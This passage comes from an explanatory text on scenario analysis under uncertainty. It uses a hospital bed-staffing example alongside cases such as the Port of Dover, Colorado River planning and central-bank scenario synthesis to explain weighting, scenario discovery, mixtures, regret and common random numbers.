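| Both | 90% | 76% | 59% |

The hospital would be short of beds about as often with 340 beds and a severe variant as with 260 beds in an ordinary winter. This comparison is useful to managers who remember an ordinary winter with 260 beds.

Each of the four figures for 340 beds is the chance of a shortage if that scenario occurs, not the overall chance that the hospital will run short this winter. Their average, 31%, would be the overall chance only if the four scenarios were equally likely, which nobody has suggested. Calculating the overall chance requires weighting each scenario by its probability.

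*Using Simulation to Incorporate Dynamic Criteria into Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Aickelin, Reps and colleagues, 2020) applies such a grid to the Port of Dover, where lorries queue at a weighbridge. Its nine scenarios combine traffic growth of 0, 10 or 20% with three values for lorries' share of traffic, from 44% to about 49%. The port could do nothing, add a lane for lorries or add a lane for other vehicles. The simulation was run 10,000 times for each of the 27 combinations of scenario and option.

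If the port did nothing, the chance that a customer would queue ranged from 0 to 34.6% across scenarios. Aickelin and colleagues also gave each scenario a probability, which produced an overall chance of 9.2%. The nearest figures for individual scenarios were 6.9% and 14.9%. With an extra lorry lane, nobody queued in eight of the nine scenarios, and 1% of customers did in the ninth.

The overall figure also depends on how traffic growth and the share of lorries are related. Aickelin and colleagues did not know how, so they assumed the two were independent, although they noted that lorry traffic falls when the economy is weak. If the two rose strictly in step, the overall figure would be 10.7% instead of 9.2%, but the 27 results in the grid would not change.

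### What varying one factor at a time misses

Multiplying the number of options for each factor gives the number of scenarios in a grid. Two yes-or-no factors make four scenarios, and ten make 1,024. Adding a choice of three staffing levels to those ten raises the total to 3,072. The hospital's model could simulate all of them in seconds, but a flood model that takes an hour per run would need nearly twelve years to run each of 1,024 scenarios a hundred times.

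A common shortcut is to change one factor at a time from a baseline, which takes 11 cells instead of 1,024. This is enough only if the effects add up. With 340 beds, low vaccination raises the hospital's chance of a shortage by 12 percentage points and a severe variant raises it by 28. Adding both to the baseline of 8% gives 49%, but the true figure is 59%.

The error at Dover is larger. If the port does nothing and traffic does not grow, raising the share of lorries to its highest value makes only 0.7% of customers queue. Traffic growth of 20% with the lowest share of lorries makes 17.8% queue. Adding these figures suggests that about 18.5% would queue with both changes, but the simulation gave 34.6%. The share of lorries looks harmless when varied alone, probably because the weighbridge still has spare capacity.

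Software can automate this shortcut, but the problem remains. *Should you make your decisions on a WhIM?* (Echterhoff, Sen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "What-If Machine" that resamples past records so that one cause becomes rarer or more common. In its example of American power cuts, reducing the share due to severe weather from 32% to 1% lowered the average repair time from 2,900 minutes to 2,490. The tool tries every cause in turn and ranks the gains, which is a quick way to find ideas. But it changes one thing at a time, and its estimates depend on the assumption that the remaining power cuts would take as long to repair as before.

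### Drawing the scenarios at random

When the grid is too large to fill in, the analyst can sample from it. Each run draws a value for every scenario factor and uncertain input, and a choice for every option. The program stores these with the result.

With ten yes-or-no factors and 10,000 runs, each of the 1,024 combinations gets about ten runs. That is too few to judge a single combination, because a 20% chance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. But each factor is present in about 5,000 runs, and each pair of factors is present together in about 2,500. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect of any factor or pair, averaged over the other factors, to within about a percentage point. Effects that appear only when four or five factors coincide are still hard to detect.

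*Scenario Space Exploration for Robust Energy Planning* uses more than 4,500 runs of an energy-system model instead of the few narrative scenarios that energy studies often compare. The runs revealed thresholds at which the cheapest mix of technologies changes, and a few narrative scenarios could easily miss them.

In such a simulation, the distribution of daily admissions represents a belief about what is likely, while the fifty-fifty draw between a severe variant and none only ensures that the runs cover both cases. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, call the second a design distribution and keep it separate from the probabilities of uncertain inputs.

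The distinction is easy to lose once all the runs are in one file. The hospital would exceed 340 beds in 31% of the runs, and a histogram of all the runs would look like an ordinary output distribution. But both the percentage and the histogram would change if the analyst drew the severe variant in a quarter of the runs. The analyst should therefore select the runs for one scenario or weight the scenarios explicitly before quoting a percentage.

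### Multichoice modelling

Kozlova and colleagues apply this kind of sampling mainly to the options. They argue that decision support has become good at exploring uncertainty, but usually only for one or a few plans chosen beforehand. In their method, the analyst lists every choice, its alternatives and the rules that connect them. For instance, a cap on a mortgage's interest rate makes sense only if the rate can vary. The program randomly draws combinations that obey all the rules, simulates each with random values of the uncertain inputs, and then looks for the choices that affect the result most.

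To compare complete combinations, they propose a number of runs:

N = 100 × (number of admissible combinations) × (number of uncertain inputs + 1)

This rule of thumb gives 200 runs per combination when there is one uncertain input, so an estimated 20% chance has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish good combinations from bad ones, but not close rivals from each other. The number of uncertain inputs does not affect the standard error of a plain average, so the last factor in the rule matters mainly to an analyst who also wants to know which inputs drive the result.

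Kozlova and colleagues' first case is a Finnish variable-rate mortgage of €250,000 over 25 years. Three yes-or-no choices make eight combinations, and the one uncertain input in the formula is whether interest rates go through a five-year crisis. The rule gives 1,600 runs, and they ran 5,000. The bank's offer had fixed monthly payments and followed the 12-month market rate. Fixed payments with the 3-month rate cost least in normal times but were among the worst choices in a crisis. They recommend a fixed term with the 3-month rate, which did well in both.

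The crisis accounted for 85% of the variation in interest costs, while the choice between a fixed payment and a fixed term accounted for only 1.6%. But the borrower can't choose whether there is a crisis, and even in normal times the best and worst contracts differed by about €20,000. The 85% also depends on the simulation's design, because the program drew a crisis in half of the runs.

They found an interest cap of 5% nearly worthless because of how they modelled the crisis. The 12-month rate starts at 2.5% and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 6.5% each year, so on average it reaches only about 4.1% after five years. A borrower who fears a sharper rise can learn little about the cap from this result.

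The second case, a Finnish company that prints concrete building elements, shows most clearly why a model needs to include options. The company first varied the inputs of its cost model one at a time and found that the price of concrete mattered most. It then drew the inputs from uniform distributions between their current and improved values and found that the cost per unit could fall by about half from €4,572. Neither analysis showed which equipment to buy, although cheaper concrete requires a new mixer and the cheapest also requires a new pump.

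Eight possible upgrades and three kinds of concrete give 768 combinations, of which the rules allow 448. The pump, one of the printing heads and the mixer had the largest effects on cost. The choice of concrete explained only 3% of the variance overall, but 92% among the combinations with both the pump and the mixer. That printing head made almost no difference once the company had the pump. Kozlova and colleagues therefore recommend the pump, then the mixer, then the cheapest concrete, which together bring the unit cost below €1,700.

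Random sampling added nothing in this case because this version of the model had no uncertain inputs. The rule of thumb called for 44,800 runs and the study used 5,000, but a single run for each of the 448 combinations would have given exact answers. The useful step was listing the upgrades and their rules.

The third case is an invented company takeover, built with advice from two specialists and simulated 100,000 times. The best strategy, with an average net value of €22.9 million, was to buy the target at once, integrate it fully, invest in the ability to shift production between the two businesses, and develop the market actively. The conventional analysis had assumed this strategy from the start. Active market development added about €3 million to that strategy but lost about €5 million when the buyer integrated the target only partly. An analyst who tested market development in only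 one version of the takeover could therefore have found it either helpful or harmful.

### Finding the scenarios in the results

In all these designs, the analyst writes the scenarios first and then computes the results. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, works in the opposite direction. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, recommends it for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. It has five steps:

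1. Agree on the options, the uncertain factors, the model and what counts as failure.
2. Run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own values for the uncertain factors.
3. Mark the futures in which the plan fails.
4. Search for simple ranges of the factors that contain most of the failures. This step is called scenario discovery.
5. Change the plan so that it does better in those ranges, and repeat.

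Suppose the hospital thinks that next winter's variant could multiply admissions by 0.8 to 1.4, and low vaccination by 1.0 to 1.2. It spreads 1,000 futures evenly over these ranges and simulates many days in each. The managers say the 340-bed plan fails in a future if demand exceeds 340 beds on more than a third of the days. This happens when the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1.27, as it does in about 401 of the futures.

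Analysts judge a rule that describes the failures by its coverage and its density. Coverage is the share of all failures that the rule contains, and density is the share of the futures inside the rule that are failures. Three possible rules give:

| Rule | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant above 1.2 | 333 | 316 | 79% | 95% |
| Variant above 1.1 | 500 | 393 | 98% | 79% |
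| Variant above 1.1 and vaccination effect above 1.1 | 250 | 237 | 59% | 95% |

Raising one measure usually lowers the other. A third criterion is that people can understand the rule. For example, "the plan fails if the variant raises admissions by more than a fifth" is easy to remember.

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the two standard programs for this search. The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) starts with all the futures and repeatedly peels off a thin slice at the edge of one factor's range, choosing the slice whose removal does most to concentrate the failures. At the end it tries putting slices back. Classification and Regression Trees (CART) splits the futures in two at a value of one factor, then splits each part again, and so on. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART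 often achieves better coverage and density but needs too many separate regions to be readable, which is why policy analysts have generally preferred PRIM.

Both programs produce rules with straight edges, but the hospital's failures lie beyond a curve, so no single rule can contain all the failures and nothing else. Some versions rotate the factors first, but this produces rules about blends of factors, which are harder to explain. ter Horst and colleagues tested a tree program that can make slanted cuts and found that it did no better than PRIM or CART. They also criticise earlier comparisons because each used its own test cases, often designed with a particular program in mind.

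Density depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it isn't a probability of failure. If the hospital had set the upper limit of the variant's multiplier at 1.6 instead of 1.4, the density of the rule "variant above 1.1" would have risen from 79% to 87%, with no change in the hospital or the virus.

### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams and water supplies, simulated the river's reservoirs month by month to 2060. It combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six water-demand scenarios and two sets of operating rules for the main reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures (Bureau of Reclamation, *System Reliability Analysis and Evaluation of Options & Strategies*, 2012).

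For the states on the lower river, the plan failed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level. Scenario discovery showed that this risk arose when a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) was combined with an eight-year drought in which flow averaged below 13 million acre-feet a year. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so the existing system was vulnerable even if the climate did not change.

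The planners then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. The simulation introduced the measures one by one as reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits. In futures with declining flows, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. A package that gave more weight to the environment cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

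One objection to counting futures is that the number from each source reflects how many sequences it could provide, not how plausible the source is. Researchers used tree rings and similar evidence to reconstruct nearly 1,250 years of river flow, and resampling that reconstruction supplied 14,928 of the 23,508 futures, or 64%. Climate models supplied 1,344, or 6%. A plan that failed in every climate-model future and in no other would still succeed in 94% of the total.

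The Bureau warned that its results "should not be interpreted as probabilistic estimates of what could happen" and were more useful for comparing strategies. This is right, but the comparison can also depend on how many futures come from each source. If one strategy does better in the tree-ring futures and another in the climate-model futures, the first will look better overall simply because there are eleven times as many tree-ring futures. Comparing the strategies within each source avoids this.

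Kozlova and colleagues object that robust decision making usually tests only a few candidate strategies. The Colorado planners did compare four packages, but each contained many measures that the simulation could introduce at different times.

It is harder to say whether anyone can choose between the packages without probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) defends the method by arguing that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive when the problem is as contested as climate change. This is persuasive for finding out how a plan could fail, but spending billions of dollars a year to guard against a severe decline in the river's flow makes sense only if the decline is likely enough. A follow-up analysis in 2015 therefore reintroduced probabilities, and found that the measures under study would probably be insufficient if the chance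 of a severe decline was about 30%.

The Bureau has since extended the approach. According to *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025), the Bureau's analysis for the period after 2026 uses a "super ensemble" that combines four methods of generating future flows. The ensemble is meant to identify the conditions that lead to bad results, not to forecast.

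## Can a set of scenarios be given probabilities and merged into one forecast?

The hospital's grid gives the 340-bed plan four chances of a shortage, from 8% in an ordinary winter to 59% if a severe variant and low vaccination come together. To merge them into one figure, the analyst gives each scenario a weight, multiplies each chance by its weight and adds up the results. The weights have to total 100%. Changing them takes no new runs, but it changes the answer a great deal:

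| Weights on neither, low vaccination, severe variant, both | Chance of needing over 260 beds | Over 300 | Over 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 66% | 47% | 31% |
| 45, 15, 30, 10% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| 60, 20, 15, 5% | 50% | 31% | 17% |

The weights in the last row follow from a 25% chance of low vaccination and a 20% chance of a severe variant, if the two are independent. The middle row doubles the chance of a severe variant to 40%. Keeping the chance of a shortage at 31% takes 340 staffed beds with equal weights but 300 with the weights in the last row, so the choice of weights changes the number of beds needed by 40.

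Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen, so the scenarios cannot overlap and together must cover every case. Each scenario also has to stand for a range, because no variant will multiply admissions by exactly 1.3. "Severe variant" might have to mean any variant that adds more than 15%, and the 37% in its cell of the grid then describes only a typical member of that range.

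People can assign these probabilities by judgement, as experts do for input distributions. According to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this for years in an internal briefing, weighting their scenarios and combining them into a full distribution. Private forecasting firms often publish weights too, because their clients want a single figure. The resulting probabilities are degrees of belief, and they are only as good as the judgement behind them. Counting scenarios and fitting weights to another forecast both seem to avoid the need for judgement.

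### Counting published scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, collects scenarios of future emissions from modelling teams around the world. Its 2022 report on mitigation sorted 1,202 of them by the warming they lead to. In 541 of them, or 45%, warming stays below 2°C with a probability of more than two thirds. Yet the same report projected warming of about 3.2°C by 2100 under the policies in place at the end of 2020. The 45% is a share of the scenarios collected and should not be read as the world's chance of staying below 2°C.

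The 45% reflects how the scenarios were produced. Modellers often start from a limit on warming or total emissions and have the model find the cheapest way to stay within it, so meeting the target is an assumption of the run. Large projects put several models through the same list of targets, and one team may contribute dozens of variants. When a model cannot meet a target, the run usually produces no scenario to submit. If one more project added 100 scenarios that stay below 2°C, the share would rise from 45% to 49%, even though neither the climate nor any policy had changed.

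Summaries of such a collection have the same weakness. For example, a widely quoted estimate is that emissions must fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. This figure is the median of the 97 scenarios that meet that target with little or no overshoot. It reasonably summarizes how the models meet the target, but it would change if one team had submitted twice as many runs.

Climate researchers have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to emission scenarios. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that the IPCC had published scenarios without probabilities, because policymakers would then make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, which do not exist for the future of a society. Schneider was right about planners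 who must act on some estimate, such as an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall. The question is less straightforward for governments, because a probability that the world will stay below 2°C is partly a forecast of their own decisions about emissions.

### Mixtures and averaged percentiles

The merged forecast is a mixture, the average of the scenarios' probability distributions weighted by the probability of each scenario. In a simulation, the analyst gets the same result by choosing a scenario at random in each run, using those probabilities, and then drawing the inputs for that scenario.

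Exceedance probabilities and averages can be combined by weighting, but percentiles cannot. In an ordinary winter, 362 beds are enough on 95% of days. That number rises to 416 with low vaccination, 471 with a severe variant and 541 with both. With weights of 60, 20, 15 and 5%, the average of these figures is 398. But the hospital would need more than 398 beds on 6.9% of days, which is more than 5%, and the merged forecast's 95th percentile is 417.

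Averaging percentiles is nevertheless a common way of merging forecasts from several models, and it makes a different assumption about why they disagree. Suppose two models forecast demand on the busiest day of the winter. Both give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 beds, but one has a mean of 240 and the other 340. The two methods give:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% | Chance of over 340 | Chance of 280 to 300 |
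|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 290 | 58 | 191 to 389 | 25% | 7% |
| Averaged percentiles | 290 | 30 | 231 to 349 | 5% | 26% |

The variance of a mixture is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, here 30² + 50², so disagreement between the models widens the forecast. Averaging the percentiles instead removes this extra width. It also gives a 26% chance to the range from 280 to 300 beds, which is unlikely under each model.

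Averaging is the better method when the forecasts disagree only because of noise. Suppose peak demand has a true mean of 290 beds and a standard deviation of 30, and many teams forecast it from small samples. Each team gets the spread right but misses the mean by a random error of about 50 beds. Averaging the percentiles of their forecasts comes close to the true distribution, while the mixture is nearly twice as wide.

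American epidemiologists used both methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected short-term forecasts from dozens of teams. It first averaged the teams' percentiles, then switched in July 2020 to taking the median at each percentile so that a single outlying model would have little effect. Between April 2020 and October 2021, its combined forecasts of deaths were more consistently accurate than those of any single team. The separate COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected several months ahead under stated assumptions about variants and vaccination. It mainly used mixtures, usually after trimming the most extreme values.

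Past accuracy can guide the choice for short-term forecasts. It helps much less with scenarios, because most sets of assumptions never come true, so their projections can't be compared with events. Emily Howerton and colleagues, who took part in the scenario project, argued in 2023 that the choice should then depend on what the disagreement between models represents. If the models represent different views of how the epidemic works, their differences reflect real uncertainty, which a mixture keeps.

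By the same reasoning, the hospital's scenarios belong in a mixture, because only one of them will happen and the difference between a severe variant and none is not an estimation error. The choice of method matters little for moderate limits, since the four distributions overlap heavily. The chance of needing over 340 beds is 17% with the mixture and 16% with averaged percentiles. The relative difference is larger at 500 beds, where the chances are 1.2% and 0.5%.

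### Fitting the weights to a reference

BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) describes how central banks now rely more on scenarios, partly because critics found their older charts of forecast uncertainty hard to interpret. The Federal Reserve's staff have for years given its interest-rate committee both kinds of information in a briefing known as the Tealbook. The December 2018 edition included a scenario of a recession caused by financial markets, but gave no probability for it. A separate probability distribution for economic growth did not describe the events that might lead to each outcome. A committee member could not have learned from either how likely that recession was.

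Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, proposed a way to weight scenarios using a full distribution for the outcome from another source, such as a statistical model or a survey. Their method, scenario synthesis, finds the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios closest to this reference distribution.

The scenarios first have to become distributions, because the Tealbook publishes only a single growth figure for each. The method used for this is entropic tilting, a relative of the principle of maximum entropy. It treats the scenario's figure as a median and, among all distributions with that median, picks the one closest to the distribution of the baseline, which is the staff's central forecast. The result has the form

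p_j(y) = k × e^(τ s(y)) × p_0(y)

where p_0 is the density of the baseline and p_j that of the scenario. When only the median is known, s(y) is 1 below that median and 0 above it. The formula therefore multiplies the baseline by one constant below the new median and by another above it, so that each side holds half the probability.

Suppose the hospital had simulated only an ordinary winter and knew only the severe variant's median demand, 312 beds. In the ordinary winter, 85.3% of runs fall below 312. To make 312 the median, the analyst multiplies the weight of each run below it by 0.5/0.853, or 0.59, and the weight of each run above it by 0.5/0.147, or 3.4. This raises the chance of needing over 340 beds from 8% to 28%. The full simulation of the severe variant gave 37%, so reweighting understates the risk by about a quarter. It can only use the ordinary winter's runs, few of which are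 far above 340. Shifting the whole distribution up by 72 beds gives 33%, which is closer in this case.

The distortion grows as the scenario gets further from the baseline. Adrian and colleagues measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the reweighted ones. For the hospital it is 50% of the original runs. For the 2018 recession scenario, far below the baseline, it was 0.6%, and the tilted distribution had two separate peaks. In the 2026 paper, Adrian and colleagues recommend that institutions produce a full distribution for each scenario, because an extreme scenario often needs a different model.

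The next requirement is a measure of closeness between the mixture f and the reference p. Imagine that a coin toss decides which of the two produces an outcome. An ideal judge who knows both distributions sees only the outcome and gives a probability to each source. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability that the judge gives to the wrong one:

rate = ∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

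It is 0.5 when the distributions are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. It has the same value whichever distribution comes first and is never infinite, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The scale is easy to misread because, near its maximum, large differences between the forecasts change the rate only slightly. Suppose the reference gives a 20% chance of needing over 340 beds and the mixture gives 40%. If we consider only whether demand passes 340, the rate is 0.2 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.429, or 0.476. That is 95% of the maximum of 0.5, even though the mixture doubles the risk.

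The computer then searches for the weights that give the highest rate. Several quite different sets may do almost equally well. For the hospital, weights of 70, 0, 25 and 5% give almost the same mixture as 60, 20, 15 and 5%, because demand under low vaccination lies about halfway between an ordinary winter and a severe variant. The chances of needing over 260, 300 and 340 beds all change by less than half a percentage point. A search for the best fit alone could move low vaccination from 20% to nothing after a tiny change in the reference. Adrian and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, maximising

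ln(rate) + ε × (sum of the logarithms of the weights)

with a very small ε. The penalty keeps every weight above zero and makes the result more stable. They also require that no scenario weigh more than the baseline.

The last component is the backstop, an artificial scenario that covers outcomes the real ones leave out. Its median is the median of the alternative scenarios' medians, its 15th percentile is the lowest of their 15th percentiles, and its 85th percentile is the highest of their 85th percentiles. For the hospital, that would give a median of 312 beds, with the middle 70% of outcomes between 213 and 465. A large weight on the backstop suggests that the scenarios miss part of the reference, but it doesn't show what might cause the missing outcomes.

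### What the weights mean

Adrian and colleagues say the weights are generally not probabilities that the scenarios will occur. They identify one exception, when the same model produces the reference and all the scenarios, and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlap. The hospital's grid could meet those conditions. But to build such a reference, the analyst would have to run the hospital's model with a 25% chance of low vaccination and a 20% chance of a severe variant, so the method would only return probabilities that someone had already entered.

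The Federal Reserve's scenarios of December 2007 show how far the weights depend on the reference. That was the month in which, as economists later determined, the recession began. One of the Tealbook's scenarios, "Credit crunch", had the economy shrinking by 0.4% over 2008. Its weight has been as high as 0.24 and as low as 0.01:

| Reference | Chance that the economy shrinks | Backstop | Weight on "Credit crunch" |
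|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff's judgement in December 2007 | 25% | None | 0.24 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters in late 2007 | 7% | None | 0.01 |
| New York Fed statistical model, applied years later | Just under 25% | Weight 0.27 | 0.08 |

The first two rows come from the 2026 paper and the third from the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper used forecasts made at the time to avoid hindsight. The staff's judgement and the statistical model gave nearly the same probability of a shrinking economy, but the weights differ threefold, largely because the backstop accounted for part of that probability.

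The mixture matched the optimistic survey better than it matched the staff's gloomier forecast, with misclassification rates of 0.452 and 0.430 respectively (a higher rate means a closer match). Matching even the gloomier forecast required more severe scenarios than the Tealbook contained. The recession turned out far worse than the "Credit crunch" scenario, so a closer match is no evidence of a better forecast.

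The rule about the baseline also affected these weights. Against the staff's forecast, "Credit crunch" and two optimistic scenarios each had the same weight as the baseline, 0.238, which suggests that the rule had capped all three. Against the survey, "More room to grow" matched better on its own (0.469) than the whole mixture did. The rule makes sense if the staff consider the baseline most likely, but it adds a judgement to a procedure meant to compare judgements with evidence.

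A scenario's weight also doesn't show whether its story is right. "Greater housing correction" received a weight of about 0.01 against both references, although a housing collapse was at the centre of the crisis. Adrian and colleagues point out that its growth forecast was too close to the baseline to improve the match. Two other scenarios, one with stronger exports and one with faster growth in the economy's capacity, both forecast growth of 1.9%. Of these two, the 2025 paper kept only the exports scenario, with a weight of 0.27, and the 2026 paper kept only the capacity scenario, with a weight of 0.24.

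A scenario's weight depends on which of its consequences the analyst looks at, although its probability should not. For December 2018, a slowdown abroad received a weight of 0.17 when the synthesis matched only economic growth and 0.38 when it matched growth and inflation together. Matching both also required an assumption about how growth and inflation depend on each other, and Adrian and colleagues used a normal copula.

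Since the mixture imitates the reference, it cannot be a better forecast, and someone who wants only the chance of a recession can read it directly from the reference. The synthesis is mainly useful for finding the parts of the reference that no scenario explains, so that staff can write the missing scenarios. In 2007 it would have indicated that the scenarios were too mild, if the staff had trusted the gloomier forecast.

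### The Bank of England and the Banque de France

The method has spread quickly among central banks. The European Central Bank published an article on it in November 2026 (Zimic 2026, in *Looking beyond the baseline*), but the most detailed results so far come from the Bank of England. In April 2026, during an energy shock from the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. In Scenario A, the shock is short and does not feed into wages and other prices. In Scenario B, energy prices stay higher for longer and have modest effects on wages and other prices. In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, and these effects are much stronger.

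Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, compared these scenarios with a regular survey of the inflation that British firms expected a year ahead. They dropped the rule about the baseline because these scenarios had none. Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. The mixture spanned 99% of the inflation risks in the survey, meaning that an outcome drawn from the survey distribution would look consistent with the mixture 99 times out of 100. Without Scenario C, the figure was 87 to 89%.

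Brignone and colleagues measured this separately for the lower, central and upper parts of the survey's distribution, but only between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The 99% therefore leaves out the most extreme fifth of outcomes, including the highest inflation. They also conclude that all three scenarios are needed to span the inflation risks. The figures support that for Scenario C, but the tiny weight on Scenario A suggests that the match would be almost as close without it.

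A second comparison concerned the Bank's own interest rate. The scenarios were the interest-rate paths that a model recommended for A, B and C, and the reference came from the prices of financial options. A and B together received three fifths of the weight and C two fifths. The mixture spanned 41% of the upper part of the reference without C and 94% with it. Option prices include compensation for risk as well as expectations, so this reference measures what people think will happen less directly. Brignone and colleagues add that the weights do not show what the Bank should do, because some risks call for early action and others only for a response once they materialise.

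The Banque de France's *Towards a method for guiding monetary policy in times of great uncertainty* (2026) also uses the weights to recommend an interest-rate path. It applies the synthesis to three scenarios from June 2025 about American tariffs, with a survey of professional forecasters as the reference. The baseline and an artificial "Other" scenario each received about 30%, a moderate scenario close to 27% and a severe one about 12%. According to the article, these weights reflect how plausible the forecasters find each scenario, not the probability that it will occur. The article then combines the best interest-rate path for each scenario into one, and describes the result as taking account of the scenarios' likelihood.

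The combined path included one more quarter-point cut before the end of 2025 than markets expected. The European Central Bank did not make that cut, because the economy held up better than expected. One outcome is weak evidence about the method, but there are two reasons to doubt the averaging. Matching the forecasters took a 30% weight on the "Other" scenario, which has no economic story, so the combined path is based only on the other three scenarios. Adrian and colleagues also warn that the right policy is not a weighted average of the policies for each scenario, because policy affects which outcomes occur and a central bank can change course as it learns which scenario it is in.

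## Which option is best, and which unknowns matter to the choice?

To get from a distribution of demand to a number of beds, the hospital has to decide what a shortage costs. Suppose that staffing a bed for a day costs 1 unit, and that each missing bed costs 4 units in transfers, cancelled operations and agency nurses. The cost of a run with b beds is then

cost = b + 4 × shortage

The expected cost of an option is the average of this over all runs. With admissions and length of stay independent, the exact figures are:

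| Beds staffed | Average missing beds | Cost of missing beds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 19.5 | 78.1 | 338.1 |
| 284 | 12.1 | 48.3 | 332.4 |
| 300 | 8.6 | 34.5 | 334.5 |
| 340 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 354.1 |

If the hospital can only choose between 260, 300 and 340 beds, 300 is the cheapest. If it can choose any number, 284 is the cheapest. Each extra bed costs 1 unit every day and saves 4 units on days when demand exceeds the beds already staffed. It is worth adding as long as the chance of such a day is above 1 in 4, and at 284 beds the chance is exactly 1 in 4.

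Expected cost changes slowly near its lowest point, so a modest error in the model does little harm. If admissions and stays have a correlation of 0.5, the best number is 295 beds, but keeping 284 costs only 0.8 units a day more than the minimum. A severe variant matters much more. It raises the best number to 369, and keeping 284 beds then costs about 63 units a day more than the minimum. The cost of a missing bed also matters, since raising it from 4 units to 8 raises the best number to 320.

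### Limits and regret

Many organisations set a limit on bad outcomes instead of assigning them a monetary value. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of continuous flying. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, who report these figures in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), want similar limits for AI, set as a maximum probability that yearly damage exceeds a stated sum.

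Limiting how often the hospital runs short of beds avoids an argument about what a death or a turned-away patient is worth, but the limit still implies a price. To run short on no more than 5% of days, the hospital needs 362 beds, at an expected cost of 370 units. By the reasoning above, 362 is the cheapest number only if each missing bed costs 20 units. Managers who accept both the 5% limit and a cost of 4 units per missing bed contradict themselves, unless the limit reflects something the price leaves out, such as public trust. The limit also treats a shortage of one bed the same as a shortage of a hundred.

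Regret is what an option cost in a run minus what the best choice would have cost if the hospital had known that run's demand. On a day that needs 350 beds, a hospital with 300 pays 500 units when it could have paid 350, so its regret is 150. On a day that needs 240 beds, its regret is 60.

Choosing the option with the least expected regret gives the same answer as choosing the one with the least expected cost. The all-knowing hospital's average cost is 247.6 units whichever option the real hospital picks, so subtracting it does not change the ranking of the options. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) uses the same equivalence in a problem about how long to keep searching among uncertain prospects.

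The rules give different answers when the hospital looks at the largest regret, which it can do without any probabilities. If it considers every demand from 147 to 392 beds, staffing 331 limits its regret to about 184 units, and no other number has a lower maximum. If it minimised the largest cost, it would staff 392. But both answers depend entirely on the ends of the range. Raising the upper end to 450 moves the least-regret choice from 331 to 374 beds, even if demand that high almost never occurs. Deciding this way is reasonable when nobody will defend a probability, but it wastes information when ten winters of records exist.

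### Comparing options on the same draws

The expected cost of 300 beds is 3.6 units lower than that of 260. If the analyst simulates each option with its own 1,000 runs, the estimated difference has a standard error of 5.8 units, and the simulation wrongly ranks 260 ahead about 27% of the time. If the analyst draws 1,000 demands once and applies both options to each, the standard error falls to 2.1 units and the wrong ranking occurs about 4% of the time. Separate draws would need about eight times as many runs to be as precise.

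The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference between two results X and Y:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

The covariance is zero when each option gets separate draws. If both options share the same draws, a method called common random numbers, a day of high demand is expensive for both, so the covariance is large and most of the noise cancels. The standard error has to be calculated from the run-by-run differences, because two separate error bars can overlap widely even when one option is clearly better.

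Giving two simulations the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, often doesn't keep them aligned. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, modelled 100,000 people over 15 years, with and without a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. Once the programme saves one mother, the simulation needs random numbers for the rest of her life, so every later number in the sequence is used for something different. According to *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), the usual approach works only if the same position in the sequence always belongs to the same event, which stops being true as soon as the simulated histories diverge.

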